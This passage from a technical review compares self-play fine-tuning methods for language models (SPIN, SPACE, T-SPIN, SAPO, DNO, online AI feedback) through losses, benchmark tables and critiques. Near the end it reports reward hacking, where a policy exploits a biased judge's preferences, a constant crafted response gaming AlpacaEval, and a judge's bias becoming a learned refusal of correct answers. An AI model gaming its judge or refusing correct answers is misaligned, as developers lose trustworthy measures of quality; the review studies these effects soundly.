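Let $r(x,u)=\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)-\log\pi_t(u\mid x)$ be the implicit reward of a response $u$ with a coefficient of 1, and let $\mu$ be the number of generated responses per target. The loss is

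$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma_\mu\big(r(x,y)\big) + \mu\log\sigma_{1/\mu}\big(-r(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \sigma_\mu(z)=\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-z}}.$$

With $\mu=1$, the setting in the main experiments, this is the sum of two ordinary logistic losses. One pulls the target's reward up and the other pushes the model's response down. Xiao and colleagues' GSIL uses the same kind of loss. The table compares it with SPIN's, with a coefficient of 1 for both:

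| Case | Change in target's log-probability | Change in model response's log-probability | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a round | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Intended change | +2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.254 |
| Identical texts, both rise | +2 | +2 | 0.693 | 2.254 |
| Identical texts, both fall | −2 | −2 | 0.693 | 2.254 |
| Displacement | −5 | −20 | 0.0000003 | 5.007 |

SPACE keeps the probability of a copied answer stable by penalising any drift when the two texts are identical. In the displacement case, SPIN gives the pair almost no weight, but SPACE still raises the target's probability with 99% of the maximum weight.

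Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum of this loss is the target distribution, and that a model that reaches it stays there. SPIN also has both properties in the exact recursion if its coefficient is 1. The practical advantage of SPACE must therefore come from how it behaves before it reaches the minimum and with limited data.

They tested it against SPIN and against self-play versions of two other preference losses, with 50,000 UltraChat targets and two epochs per round. IPO pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value $1/(2\tau)$ by squared error:

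$$L_{\text{S-IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

SimPO drops the reference policy, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and asks for a lead of at least $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{S-SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y'|}\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

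| Method | Mistral-7B, rounds 1 / 3 / 5 | Zephyr-7B, rounds 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 / 49.33 / 48.57 | 46.69 / 48.25 / 47.26 |
| Self-play IPO | 48.54 / 48.24 / 48.42 | 46.22 / 44.62 / 44.76 |
| Self-play SimPO | 49.11 / 48.83 / 49.36 | 45.54 / 45.30 / 44.76 |
| SPACE | 50.18 / 51.83 / 52.43 | 47.42 / 48.46 / 49.00 |

SimPO's average of 49.36 includes an MMLU-Pro score of 39.40, about ten points above its scores in other rounds. If that is a misprint for 29.40, the average is 48.36. On Zephyr-7B, self-play IPO's GSM8K score fell from 32.26 in the second round to 16.72 in the third.

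SimPO has no mismatch between training and generation, but it still failed to keep improving. Removing the reference policy is evidently not enough to sustain improvement when the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores.

SPACE improved in all five rounds on both models. But on Zephyr-7B it led SPIN by only 0.2 points after three rounds, and most of its final lead came from SPIN's decline in the later rounds.

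In the Mistral-7B logs, the targets' reward rose in the first round, as intended. In the next two rounds it stayed around zero, and the margin grew because the model's own responses became less likely. SPACE had stopped the displacement without making the targets any more likely. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model exploring the neighbourhood of the best distribution.

Generating three responses per target instead of one raised the first-round average on Mistral-7B from 50.18 to 51.25, but increased the round's duration from 4.0 to 11.3 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Two rounds with one response per target reached 51.48 in 8.1 hours, so adding a second round was the better use of time.

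### T-SPIN: a comparison with the starting point

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, makes two changes to SPIN. It adds a third response $y_0$ for each prompt, which the initial model writes once before training, and it removes the reference policy. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\big],$$

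with $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ as before. The first term ranks the target above the latest model's response. The second ranks that response above the initial model's, and it still has something to compare when the target and the latest response have become identical.

T-SPIN removes the reference policy by changing the opponent's objective. In SPIN, the opponent maximises its score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous model, while in T-SPIN it maximises its score $c$ plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its own distribution. Its best policy is then proportional to $e^{c(x,y)/\alpha}$, with no reference policy as a factor. Setting $c=\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ makes the trained model that best policy, as the log-ratio does in SPIN.

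The score is now the log-probability that governs generation. In the earlier worked example, a target rose from −60 to −55 and the model's response fell from −40 to −44, and SPIN's loss on the pair dropped to 0.341. T-SPIN's first term, with $\alpha=1$, is still about 11 at that point, because the rejected response remains far more likely. (Anyone implementing the method from the paper should note that its appendix misprints the derivative of the logistic loss as $-\sigma(z)$. It is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the misprinted version would give the most weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.)

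A drawback of this fix, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a perfect imitator is no longer a stable point. Suppose the targets and the current model both give A 80% of the time and B 20%. Pairs with A as the target and B as the response are then as common as the reverse, so the first term is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability. With the default $\beta$ of 0.1 and an initial model that gives each 50%, the full loss is lowest when the policy gives A 54%. A round trained all the way to that minimum would undo most of what the model had learned. Real training stops well short of the minimum, as it does in SPIN, but T-SPIN lacks the guarantee that SPIN and SPACE have. T-SPIN also doesn't correct for length, so a long target can have a lower log-probability than a short response just because it is longer.

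The experiments used $\alpha=1$, and $\beta=0$ in the first round, when the latest and the initial model are the same.

| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Same, without the comparison to $y_0$ | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN, Mistral-7B | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

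T-SPIN improved both models in every round, and the added comparison with the initial model's responses clearly helped. It helped most in the second round, adding 3.1 points. About half of that gain came from IFEval, which checks whether answers follow verifiable instructions such as a minimum length. After one round of training, a model's responses are still easy to tell from the targets, so the extra term can't have worked mainly by making up for the loss of that difference. It may instead limit how far the first term lowers the probability of the model's recent responses.

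The paper's main claim is that T-SPIN matches SFT with a quarter of the samples. SFT on the full 200,000 UltraChat examples averaged 42.01 starting from Zephyr-7B and 44.17 starting from Mistral-7B. With 50,000 examples, T-SPIN passed these scores in its second round on Zephyr-7B and its fourth on Mistral-7B. SFT on the same 50,000 examples reached only 40.65 on Zephyr-7B.

The Zephyr result is weaker than it looks, because that checkpoint had already been through SFT on all of UltraChat200k before T-SPIN began. Mistral-7B is the fairer test. T-SPIN needed four rounds on that model, and three-quarters of the fourth round's gain came from a ten-point jump on IFEval. T-SPIN also saves only target responses, not computation, because the model trains on every target eight times over four rounds of two epochs each, alongside one or two generated responses.

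### Replay and averaging

Self-augmented preference optimization (SAPO) addresses how quickly the rejected responses go out of date. SPIN generates all of them before a round begins, and they stay fixed while the policy changes. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, generate them continuously instead. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and targets, and cut each target at random into a beginning, a middle of up to 256 tokens, and an end.
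2. Have an averaged copy of the policy rewrite the middle, given the prompt and the beginning.
3. Put the new middle between the original beginning and end to make the rejected response.
4. Store the pair in a replay buffer, a queue of 2,000 pairs that discards the oldest first.
5. Train the policy on pairs drawn from the buffer, favouring those it has used least.
6. Update the averaged copy.

The copy's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's. Every two steps, each weight in the copy becomes the average of its old value and the policy's current value, so the copy follows the policy closely but smooths out sudden changes.

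Yin and colleagues tried this with the DPO loss and with ORPO, which needs no reference policy and adds a preference term to ordinary SFT:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{1-\pi_\theta}.$$

The targets were the preferred responses from a set of 7,600 multi-turn dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had judged. The table gives leaderboard averages:

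| Model and loss | Trained on the judged pairs | SPIN | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | 66.57 | 65.24 | 67.36 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 64.23 | 59.51 | 65.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 63.26 | 64.38 | 65.21 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 63.63 | 64.57 | 64.68 |

SAPO's lead over SPIN was large with ORPO and small with DPO. SAPO also scored higher on MT-Bench in all four settings, but SPIN had the better length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with both Llama models.

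Splicing new text into the target contributed little. When the averaged model wrote whole responses instead, the leaderboard average for Llama 3 with ORPO fell only from 67.36 to 67.18, and IFEval rose from 50.4 to 52.0. Generating the responses with the current policy rather than the averaged model lowered IFEval to 36.7. Spliced pairs also share most of their text, which should make displacement more likely, according to Razin and colleagues. ORPO's SFT term works against displacement, which may be why SAPO had a larger lead with ORPO.

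With DPO, the choice of reference policy also affected results. Llama 3 scored 44.3 on IFEval with a fixed reference, 47.1 with one that periodically copied the policy, and 48.3 with the moving average. Alami and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for SPIN, where drawing rejected responses from several past policies and adding a KL penalty towards the base model both improved results.

### Matching the repair to the symptom

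No study has compared SPACE, T-SPIN and SAPO directly, so the choice among them must depend on which failures each loss can correct. Five quantities are enough to distinguish these failures: the two implicit rewards, the two raw log-probabilities, and the loss on held-out pairs.

| What the logs show | Likely failure | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The margin grows but the target's own reward is negative | Displacement | SPACE, or an added SFT term; remove the most similar pairs |
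| The target leads on reward but stays far behind on log-probability per token | Mismatch with generation | T-SPIN |
| The loss is near zero early in the round, and new samples hardly change | Stalling | SAPO's continuous generation, or a larger coefficient so that smaller changes end the round and the next begins with fresh responses |
| Scores swing from checkpoint to checkpoint | Noisy updates | A moving average for the reference and for generation; a lower learning rate |
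| Many responses are exact copies of the target | Cancellation | SPACE, which holds the copied answers in place |

SPACE is the easiest to try because it changes only the loss in an existing SPIN run. T-SPIN does not need to hold a reference policy in memory, but it has to keep the initial model's responses. SAPO requires the most engineering, since generation and training have to run together.

If the held-out loss stays at 0.693 and the targets' log-probabilities are steady and close to those of the model's own responses, the run may not need repair. Li and colleagues point out that the targets limit how much a model can improve by imitating them. If nobody can tell the model's responses from the targets, the model has reached that limit, and more rounds on the same data can only add noise.

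## When the model's own response is the better one

SPIN and APO can make a model worse even when training runs smoothly, because neither method checks which response in a pair is better. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) criticised both methods for this in *Direct Nash Optimization*, objecting to the "very limiting assumption" that the teacher, the source of the target responses, is better than the model being trained, regardless of what an annotator would say. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the criticism of SPIN and adds that the method may penalise valid responses just because they differ from the target.

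Sometimes the model's own response is better than the target, so the pair has the wrong label and training lowers the probability of the better response. The model is also trained only to match its targets, so nothing in the training pushes it to surpass them. Chen and colleagues concede this second limitation in their paper's closing discussion and suggest changing the targets during training to overcome it.

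### A step down to the targets

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and A is better than B. The targets give A only 30% of the time, but the model already gives it 60% of the time. SPIN then builds these pairs:

| Target | Model's response | Share of pairs | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12% | A |
| B | A | 42% | B |
| Same answer | Same answer | 46% | neither |

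The worse answer is the preferred one in 78% of the pairs that can affect training. The best margin for A over B is $\log(0.12/0.42)$, or −1.25. With a coefficient $\lambda$ of 1, an exact round adds this to the model's log-odds of 0.41, giving −0.85. The model then gives A 30% of the time, which is half its previous share of good answers and exactly the share in its targets.

Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so the damage would be slower, but it would go in the same direction.

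The ceiling applies separately to each kind of prompt. If the target responses are better than the model's own on requests for advice but worse on arithmetic, SPIN can improve the model's advice and damage its arithmetic in the same round. An average over many tests shows only the net effect.

### How DNO lets either response win

DNO starts from a different score. The reward for a response is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a fresh response from the current policy:

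$$r_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Rosset and colleagues use win rates because preferences can be circular. An annotator may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no fixed set of scores can represent this cycle.

An exact round of DNO multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the annotator in the example always prefers A to B and has no preference between two identical answers. When the model gives A 60% of the time, A beats a random response from the model with probability 0.7, and B does with probability 0.2. With $\eta=1$, the share of A rises from 60% to 71%, whatever the targets contain.

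Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact round never produces a policy that the annotator likes less than the previous one. Tsai and colleagues point out that the practical version doesn't inherit this guarantee, because it relies on a finite number of samples and on a language model's ratings. In that version, each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
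2. GPT-4 Turbo scores these responses side by side with its own answer, which is the target. It gives up to six points, starting with one for a response that is formatted as an answer. A response needs to be entirely correct to get five, and also concise and expert to get six.
3. A response with a score of five or six can be the preferred one in a pair. The rejected response must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response is the model's own.
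4. Some older pairs join the new ones: at most 30% of those from the previous round, 15% of those from the round before, and so on.
5. The policy trains on all these pairs for one epoch, with its version from the start of the round as the reference policy.

DNO uses the DPO loss, as SPIN does, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose pairs. Suppose the target scores 5 and the model's five responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The table compares three rules for choosing pairs, including a restricted form of DNO that Rosset and colleagues also tested, which keeps a pair only if the target is the preferred response and the scores confirm it.

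| Rule | Target preferred | Model's response preferred to the target | Model's response preferred to another of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, with five samples | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed target wins only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DNO | 2 | 1 | 7 |

SPIN trains the model away from its best response, which scored 6, and from the response that tied with the target. The restricted rule drops the pairs containing these two responses, along with the pair in which the target leads by only one point. DNO also trains the model towards its best response.

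### The controlled comparison

Rosset and colleagues ran all three rules for three rounds, starting from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Each round used a different third of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the targets. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
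| Starting model | 6.99 | 10.76 | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, four epochs | 7.96 | 11.62 | 6.92 | 1,420 |
| SPIN | 16.13 | 16.18 | 7.55 | 1,922 |
| Confirmed target wins only | 19.21 | 21.61 | 7.46 | 1,795 |
| DNO | 24.97 | 22.59 | 7.48 | 2,228 |

DNO leads SPIN by almost nine points in the uncorrected win rate. This is more than four standard errors, so the choice of prompts in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs might explain part of it, since the table has one result per method.

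The length correction changes which part of the criticism the results support. Without the correction, moving from SPIN to training only on pairs where the target is confirmed to be better adds 3.1 points to the win rate, and letting the model's responses win adds another 5.8. With the correction, these gains are 5.4 points and only 1.0. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it is imperative to let the model learn from comparisons it wins, but their corrected figures give much stronger support to a more modest recommendation to discard pairs where the target isn't clearly better.

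Even that conclusion needs care, because the restricted rule removes ties and narrow wins as well as wrong labels, and it leaves far fewer pairs. In the third round it produced 9,900 new pairs, while SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000. A separate experiment suggests that the filtering itself helps. One epoch of DPO on all 63,000 of UltraFeedback's existing pairs gave a win rate of 9.60, while training on only the 42,000 pairs with a clear difference in score gave 11.60, despite fewer training steps.

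SPIN still more than doubled the starting model's win rate. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers barely changed that rate, so distillation alone doesn't explain SPIN's gain. The result is again less impressive after controlling for length, because two more epochs of SFT on Orca's own training data raised the length-controlled win rate to 15.90, almost the same as SPIN's 16.18.

MT-Bench doesn't show the same ranking. SPIN scored 7.55 and DNO 7.48, a difference smaller than the 0.11 that NVIDIA's developers treat as noise. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. That is reasonable, but the evidence against SPIN in conversation then comes from a single benchmark.

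Both methods made Orca-2.5 worse at school mathematics. It solved 63.5% of the GSM8K problems at the start, 44.8% after SPIN and 54.2% after DNO. This test accounts for DNO's whole lead over SPIN on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they averaged 67.5 and 66.0. On the other five tests, the two models were within about a point of each other. Wrong labels may explain why SPIN lost more, but they can't easily explain why DNO also lost nine points. SPIN had raised the GSM8K score in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but their model started at only 26.8%, so it had much less mathematical ability to lose than Orca-2.5.

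Rosset and colleagues also re-implemented the SPIN baseline with different settings. Most of their experiments used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times the highest rate in Chen and colleagues' runs. If the SPIN run used that rate too, the policy may have moved much further in each round. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* argues that later rounds of SPIN can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. The result after three rounds therefore doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

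### How often the model won

GPT-4 Turbo's scores give a direct estimate of how often the fixed ranking is wrong. Each column covers the responses sampled at the start of a round, so the first column is for the starting model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's responses that beat the target, out of five, under DNO | 0.49 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| The same, when training on confirmed target wins only | 0.49 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
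| Prompts where the best of five beat the target, under DNO | 15.9% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| DNO's new pairs in which the model's response beat the target | 7% | 19% | 64% |

Rosset and colleagues emphasise the 64%, but this figure overstates how often the model won. It is a share of the selected pairs, and the model's response needed a lead of only one point for a pair to be selected, while the target needed two. Each prompt also had five responses from the model and only one target.

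The first row is the better guide to SPIN's labels. If SPIN had used the same responses, it would have mislabelled about 10% of the pairs in the first round, 24% in the second and 38% in the third. With responses from a model trained on confirmed target wins, it would have mislabelled 26% in the third round. Rosset and colleagues don't report scores for SPIN's own responses, which may have been better or worse than these.

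The scores are somewhat unstable. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers averaged 4.99 in the first round but only 4.62 and 4.59 in the next two, although they had all been written in advance. Rosset and colleagues aren't sure whether this is a harmless artefact or a sign of a deeper problem. The answers were scored next to the model's responses, so their scores may have fallen as the model's responses improved. The prompts also changed from round to round.

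### What the ratings cost

Rosset and colleagues also ran DNO on about 600,000 prompts, split into six rounds. In each round, generating the responses took 18 to 24 hours on ten machines with eight A100 GPUs each and cost about $6,000. Rating them used about 450 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens, and cost about $34,000. Training was the cheapest step, taking 12 to 24 hours on two machines. Over six rounds, generation and rating therefore cost about $240,000, 85% of it for ratings. SPIN needs no ratings, so it avoids that expense, and it can use one response per prompt instead of five.

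This larger run reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.05%, although after the first round the model scored 8.96%, lower than before training. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 at the start to 6.97 at the end, and its answers became more than twice as long.

In the smaller run, the average response grew from 162 to 671 words after one round, then fell to 361. One sample answer from the first round, about when the Earth will run out of fresh water, ends with a summary, a conclusion, references and four notes. The scoring instructions specify concise answers, but evidently this didn't prevent the extra length. Replacing the fixed ranking with an annotator removes some wrong labels but adds the annotator's own weaknesses to the training data.

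### The re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of DNO in November 2026, based on experiments from 2024. They tested the rules for choosing pairs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger starting point than Orca-2.5. GPT-4o wrote the targets, rated the responses and judged the final comparisons against GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4.

| Rule | Against GPT-4o: length-controlled / uncorrected | Against the older GPT-4: length-controlled / uncorrected | Average length in characters |
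|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 / 35.51 | 49.64 / 62.19 | 2,237 |
| Target always preferred | 35.17 / 41.99 | 50.30 / 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Confirmed target wins only | 37.98 / 38.62 | 60.16 / 60.51 | 4,802 |
| DNO | 43.90 / 41.77 | 69.46 / 64.21 | 5,324 |

When scores are corrected for length, the three rules rank in the same order as in Rosset and colleagues' experiments, with a gap of nearly nine points between DNO and the fixed ranking. Without the correction, that gap disappears against GPT-4o, and the fixed ranking scores highest against the older GPT-4.

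The correction shrank DNO's lead over SPIN from 8.8 points to 6.4 in Rosset and colleagues' study, but it created DNO's whole lead in Tsai and colleagues' study. There, it lowered the score for the fixed ranking by almost seven points and raised DNO's by two, even though DNO's answers were the longest. The correction normally lowers a wordy model's score, so this result is a reason to examine the answers themselves. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the correction for such long responses. In their main DNO run, about 5% of the answers were at or near the limit of 4,096 tokens, so a few very long texts inflated the average length.

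Every result comes from a single run, and scores can vary considerably between similar runs. Another run of the full procedure scored 45.32, close to the 43.90 in the table. But a run with the usual two-point lead scored only 37.72 in a series of experiments on the size of the required lead, which used separate scripts and fewer training steps. Differences in implementation thus moved the score by six points, about two-thirds of the gap between DNO and the fixed ranking.

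The baseline also differs slightly from SPIN. It keeps SPIN's rule that the target always wins, but it uses new targets written by GPT-4o, whereas SPIN reuses the ones from SFT. The new targets should have made the fixed ranking more accurate than usual, at least at first. The comparison tests the rule on a small model that had already been extensively trained, which is closer to how a developer would use the rule today than Chen and colleagues' experiment was.

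Tsai and colleagues also counted the selected pairs. The share in which the preferred response was the model's own rose from 48.8% to 66.4% and then 71.7%. Many of those pairs set two of the model's responses against each other, so they don't all contradict the fixed ranking. Looking only at pairs that include the target gives a clearer comparison across the two studies:

| Model | Pairs won by the model, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
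|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 against GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 49% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | 9% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 against GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 29% |

The selection rules favour the model here too, so the change across rounds is more informative than the results in any single round. For Mistral, the targets still won most of the selected pairs in the third round, and their average rating was still higher, at 4.66 compared with 4.13 for the model's responses. How soon the assumption fails depends on how far behind its teacher the model starts.

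### One model as teacher, rater and judge

In both studies, the model that wrote the targets also rated the pairs and judged the final answers. A judge model tends to favour models trained on its own text, an effect known as preference leakage. The measurements of this effect come from other experiments, so one cannot simply subtract it from the DNO results.

The direction of this bias isn't obvious because it enters at two points. During rating, GPT-4o may score its own answers too highly, which would hide some of the model's wins and make the fixed ranking look more accurate than it is. In the final evaluation, GPT-4o may favour whichever model writes most like it. This should help the fixed ranking at least as much as DNO, because the fixed ranking uses GPT-4o's answer as the preferred response in every pair.

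DNO has a different advantage when the judge that supplied its training ratings also evaluates the results. Training on those ratings can teach it to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including qualities that people don't value. The SPIN-style model is trained without ratings. A lead for DNO under the same judge could therefore come partly from fitting that judge's preferences, and measuring how much would require a different judge or human evaluators.

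Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with Llama 3.1 70B but kept GPT-4o as the judge. The 8B model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose by 8.4 points over the starting model, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o rated the responses. The 5.2-point difference might come from GPT-4o's better ratings or from GPT-4o favouring models trained on its own preferences, and the experiment can't separate the two. With Mistral Large as the rater, Mistral 7B kept 82% of its gain. Tsai and colleagues didn't record the source of the targets in these runs, so the results only support a claim about the rating step.

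The benchmark can also be gamed. Tsai and colleagues cite a result in which giving the same specially crafted response to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Nothing suggests that the DNO models exploited the benchmark this way, but the result shows that a high win rate under one judge is weak evidence of quality on its own.

A program can sometimes identify wrong labels without relying on a language model's opinion. In Xie's spreadsheet experiments, a program confirmed that SPIN had labelled many correct formulas as rejected, even in the first round.

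### How far the assumption holds

A defender of SPIN can reply that the assumption is mostly true when the method is most useful. Chen and colleagues started from the observation that the model's responses are still worse than the targets after SFT, and the counts from both re-implementations are consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo judged about 10% of Orca-2.5's first responses better than the target, so by that measure about 90% of the labels were right, which is better than many annotators manage. This defence holds for one round, or perhaps two, against a clearly stronger teacher, but not for a long run or for tasks like spreadsheet formulas, where many different answers are correct from the start.

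Another reply is that SPIN, as a form of imitation learning, never needed the target to be better in every pair. A pair with the worse answer on top is part of the information about how common each answer should be. The two-answer example shows how this works with a coefficient of 1:

| Targets give A | Model gives A | Informative pairs that favour the worse answer | Model after one exact round |
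|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 78% | 30% |

In the first row, one informative pair in five has the wrong label, and the model still improves by 30 points. In the second, half the labels are wrong, and the model neither improves nor worsens. Wrong labels can therefore be harmless when a method's only purpose is imitation.

This defence of SPIN against the charge of wrong labels depends on accepting the ceiling. An annotator would favour A in every informative pair in the second row, and those labels could push the model well past 80%, but SPIN gains nothing from the same pairs. The defence also depends on the pairs balancing out. A real dataset usually has one target for each prompt, so if that target is poor, no other pair for the same prompt favours the better answer, and the model has to learn the right balance from other prompts.

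*Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives APO a further defence by continuing to train the reward model on human comparisons. In the third row of the table, a reward model trained only on the fixed ranking would score A, the better answer, 1.25 points below B. If half of the human pairs also compare A with B, and people chose A in 80% of those, a weight of 1 on the human pairs gives the two answers equal scores. A weight of 2 puts A 0.39 points above B, so the policy step would train the model towards A even though most of the new pairs rank B higher.

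The weight in APO's experiments had to be fairly large, so this kind of correction is plausible. It works only where the human comparisons cover the relevant difference. Those comparisons came from an older assistant, and they may contain little information about the kinds of answer where a newer model is better than its targets.

Neither Rosset and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues tested APO, so their results support only the criticism of SPIN's rule. The criticism of APO rests on its design. APO's own experiments can't show whether that criticism is right, because they paired answers from two weak seven-billion-parameter models with target answers from GPT-4, which were probably better most of the time.

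### An audit for each round

A developer doesn't have to guess when the assumption fails. Rating a small sample of pairs before each round is enough to estimate how often the model already wins, at a tiny fraction of DNO's cost. The comparison of targets and responses suggested earlier for choosing a teacher can serve as the first measurement, with some additions for tracking change:

1. Set aside 300 prompts with targets, keep them out of training, and use the same ones every round. Both DNO studies changed prompts between rounds and couldn't tell harder prompts from a drift in the ratings.
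2. Sample one response to each prompt from the current model. Taking the best of five would overstate how often SPIN's labels are wrong.
3. Hide where the responses came from, and remove obvious clues such as a model's name. If the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, count it as a tie.
4. Ask people to judge about 50 of the pairs, also blind, to see how often the judge is wrong.
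5. Record wins, ties and lengths for each type of prompt.

This takes 600 judge calls per round, two for each pair. Tsai and colleagues' procedure needed about 21,000 rating calls per round, each covering six responses.

Errors by the judge make the model's share of wins look closer to half than it is. If the judge picks the wrong response in a fraction $e$ of the pairs, regardless of who wrote it, and the model's true share of wins is $w$, the measured share is

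$$w_{\text{measured}} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e.$$

With an error rate of 20%, a true share of 10% would appear as 26%, and a true share of 40% as 44%. The human judgements give a rough value for the error rate $e$, from which the true share $w$ can be calculated. The correction is only approximate because judges make more mistakes on close pairs, and it can't remove a bias towards one side, such as a preference for longer answers. Repeating the count on pairs of similar length gives some idea of the length bias.

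The most important threshold is a model win rate of one half, excluding ties. Above it, matching the targets would make the model worse in the judge's view, as in the example where A falls from 60% to 30%. With 300 pairs and few ties, the standard error near one half is just under three percentage points. A cautious developer would therefore abandon the fixed ranking once the model's win rate reaches about 45%, since the true rate could already be one half.

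No study has tested such a cut-off, and the overall share can hide large differences between types of prompt. Suppose 60 of the 300 prompts are mathematics problems, and the model wins 70% of those and 15% of the rest. Its overall share is only 26%, which looks safe, but another round would train the model away from its own mathematics answers, most of which are the better ones. The developer could leave the mathematics prompts out of the next round. With only 60 prompts, the standard error of the mathematics share is about six percentage points, so it is worth rating more pairs of any type where the model seems to be ahead.

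## Ways to let the model's own response win

If a model's responses are often better than their targets, a developer can have a judge compare each pair instead of always ranking the target higher. This reduces the number of wrong labels only if the judge misranks a smaller share of pairs than the share in which the model's response is better.

GPT-4 agrees with people in a little over 80% of comparisons, so as a rough guide its labels are better than the fixed ranking once the model's response is better than the target in more than 20% of pairs. For small models that judge their own responses, the threshold is about 30%, because they are right a little less than 70% of the time. This estimate leaves out that a judge can also choose between two of the model's own responses and so train the model past its targets. SPACE and T-SPIN can't do this because both still rank the target first.

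### An outside model compares two fresh responses

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simplest replacement, online AI feedback. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO or a similar loss. The larger model scores the pair in both orders, and the method averages the scores. Because the policy writes both responses, the method needs a set of prompts but no target responses.

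The policy in the experiments was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the largest. When human raters compared online DPO with ordinary DPO, online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8% on summaries of Reddit posts. The figures were 59% and 20% on helpfulness, and 60% and 4% on harmlessness. Ordinary DPO learned from human labels on older responses, so the two methods differed in both the judge and the responses. AI labels alone don't explain the result, because in a four-way comparison on the summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time and RLAIF, which also uses a language model's labels, only 3% of the time.

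A developer can change what the judge rewards by rewriting its instructions. When Guo and colleagues changed the instructions to favour shorter summaries, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the summaries were still better than the SFT model's.

The policy also learns unintended preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they still had biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, model-specific style and answer order. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B against a deliberately biased judge. The policy learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets, but it did not exploit every bias. Some of the affected models lost very little on general benchmarks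 such as Arena-Hard, so a developer looking only at those scores could miss the problem.

Using several judges helps only if they have different weaknesses, because a panel doesn't remove a bias that all its judges share. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge's mild bias against one kind of answer can become a rule in the trained model, which then refuses to give correct answers it has learned.

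### Confident verdicts on nearly identical responses

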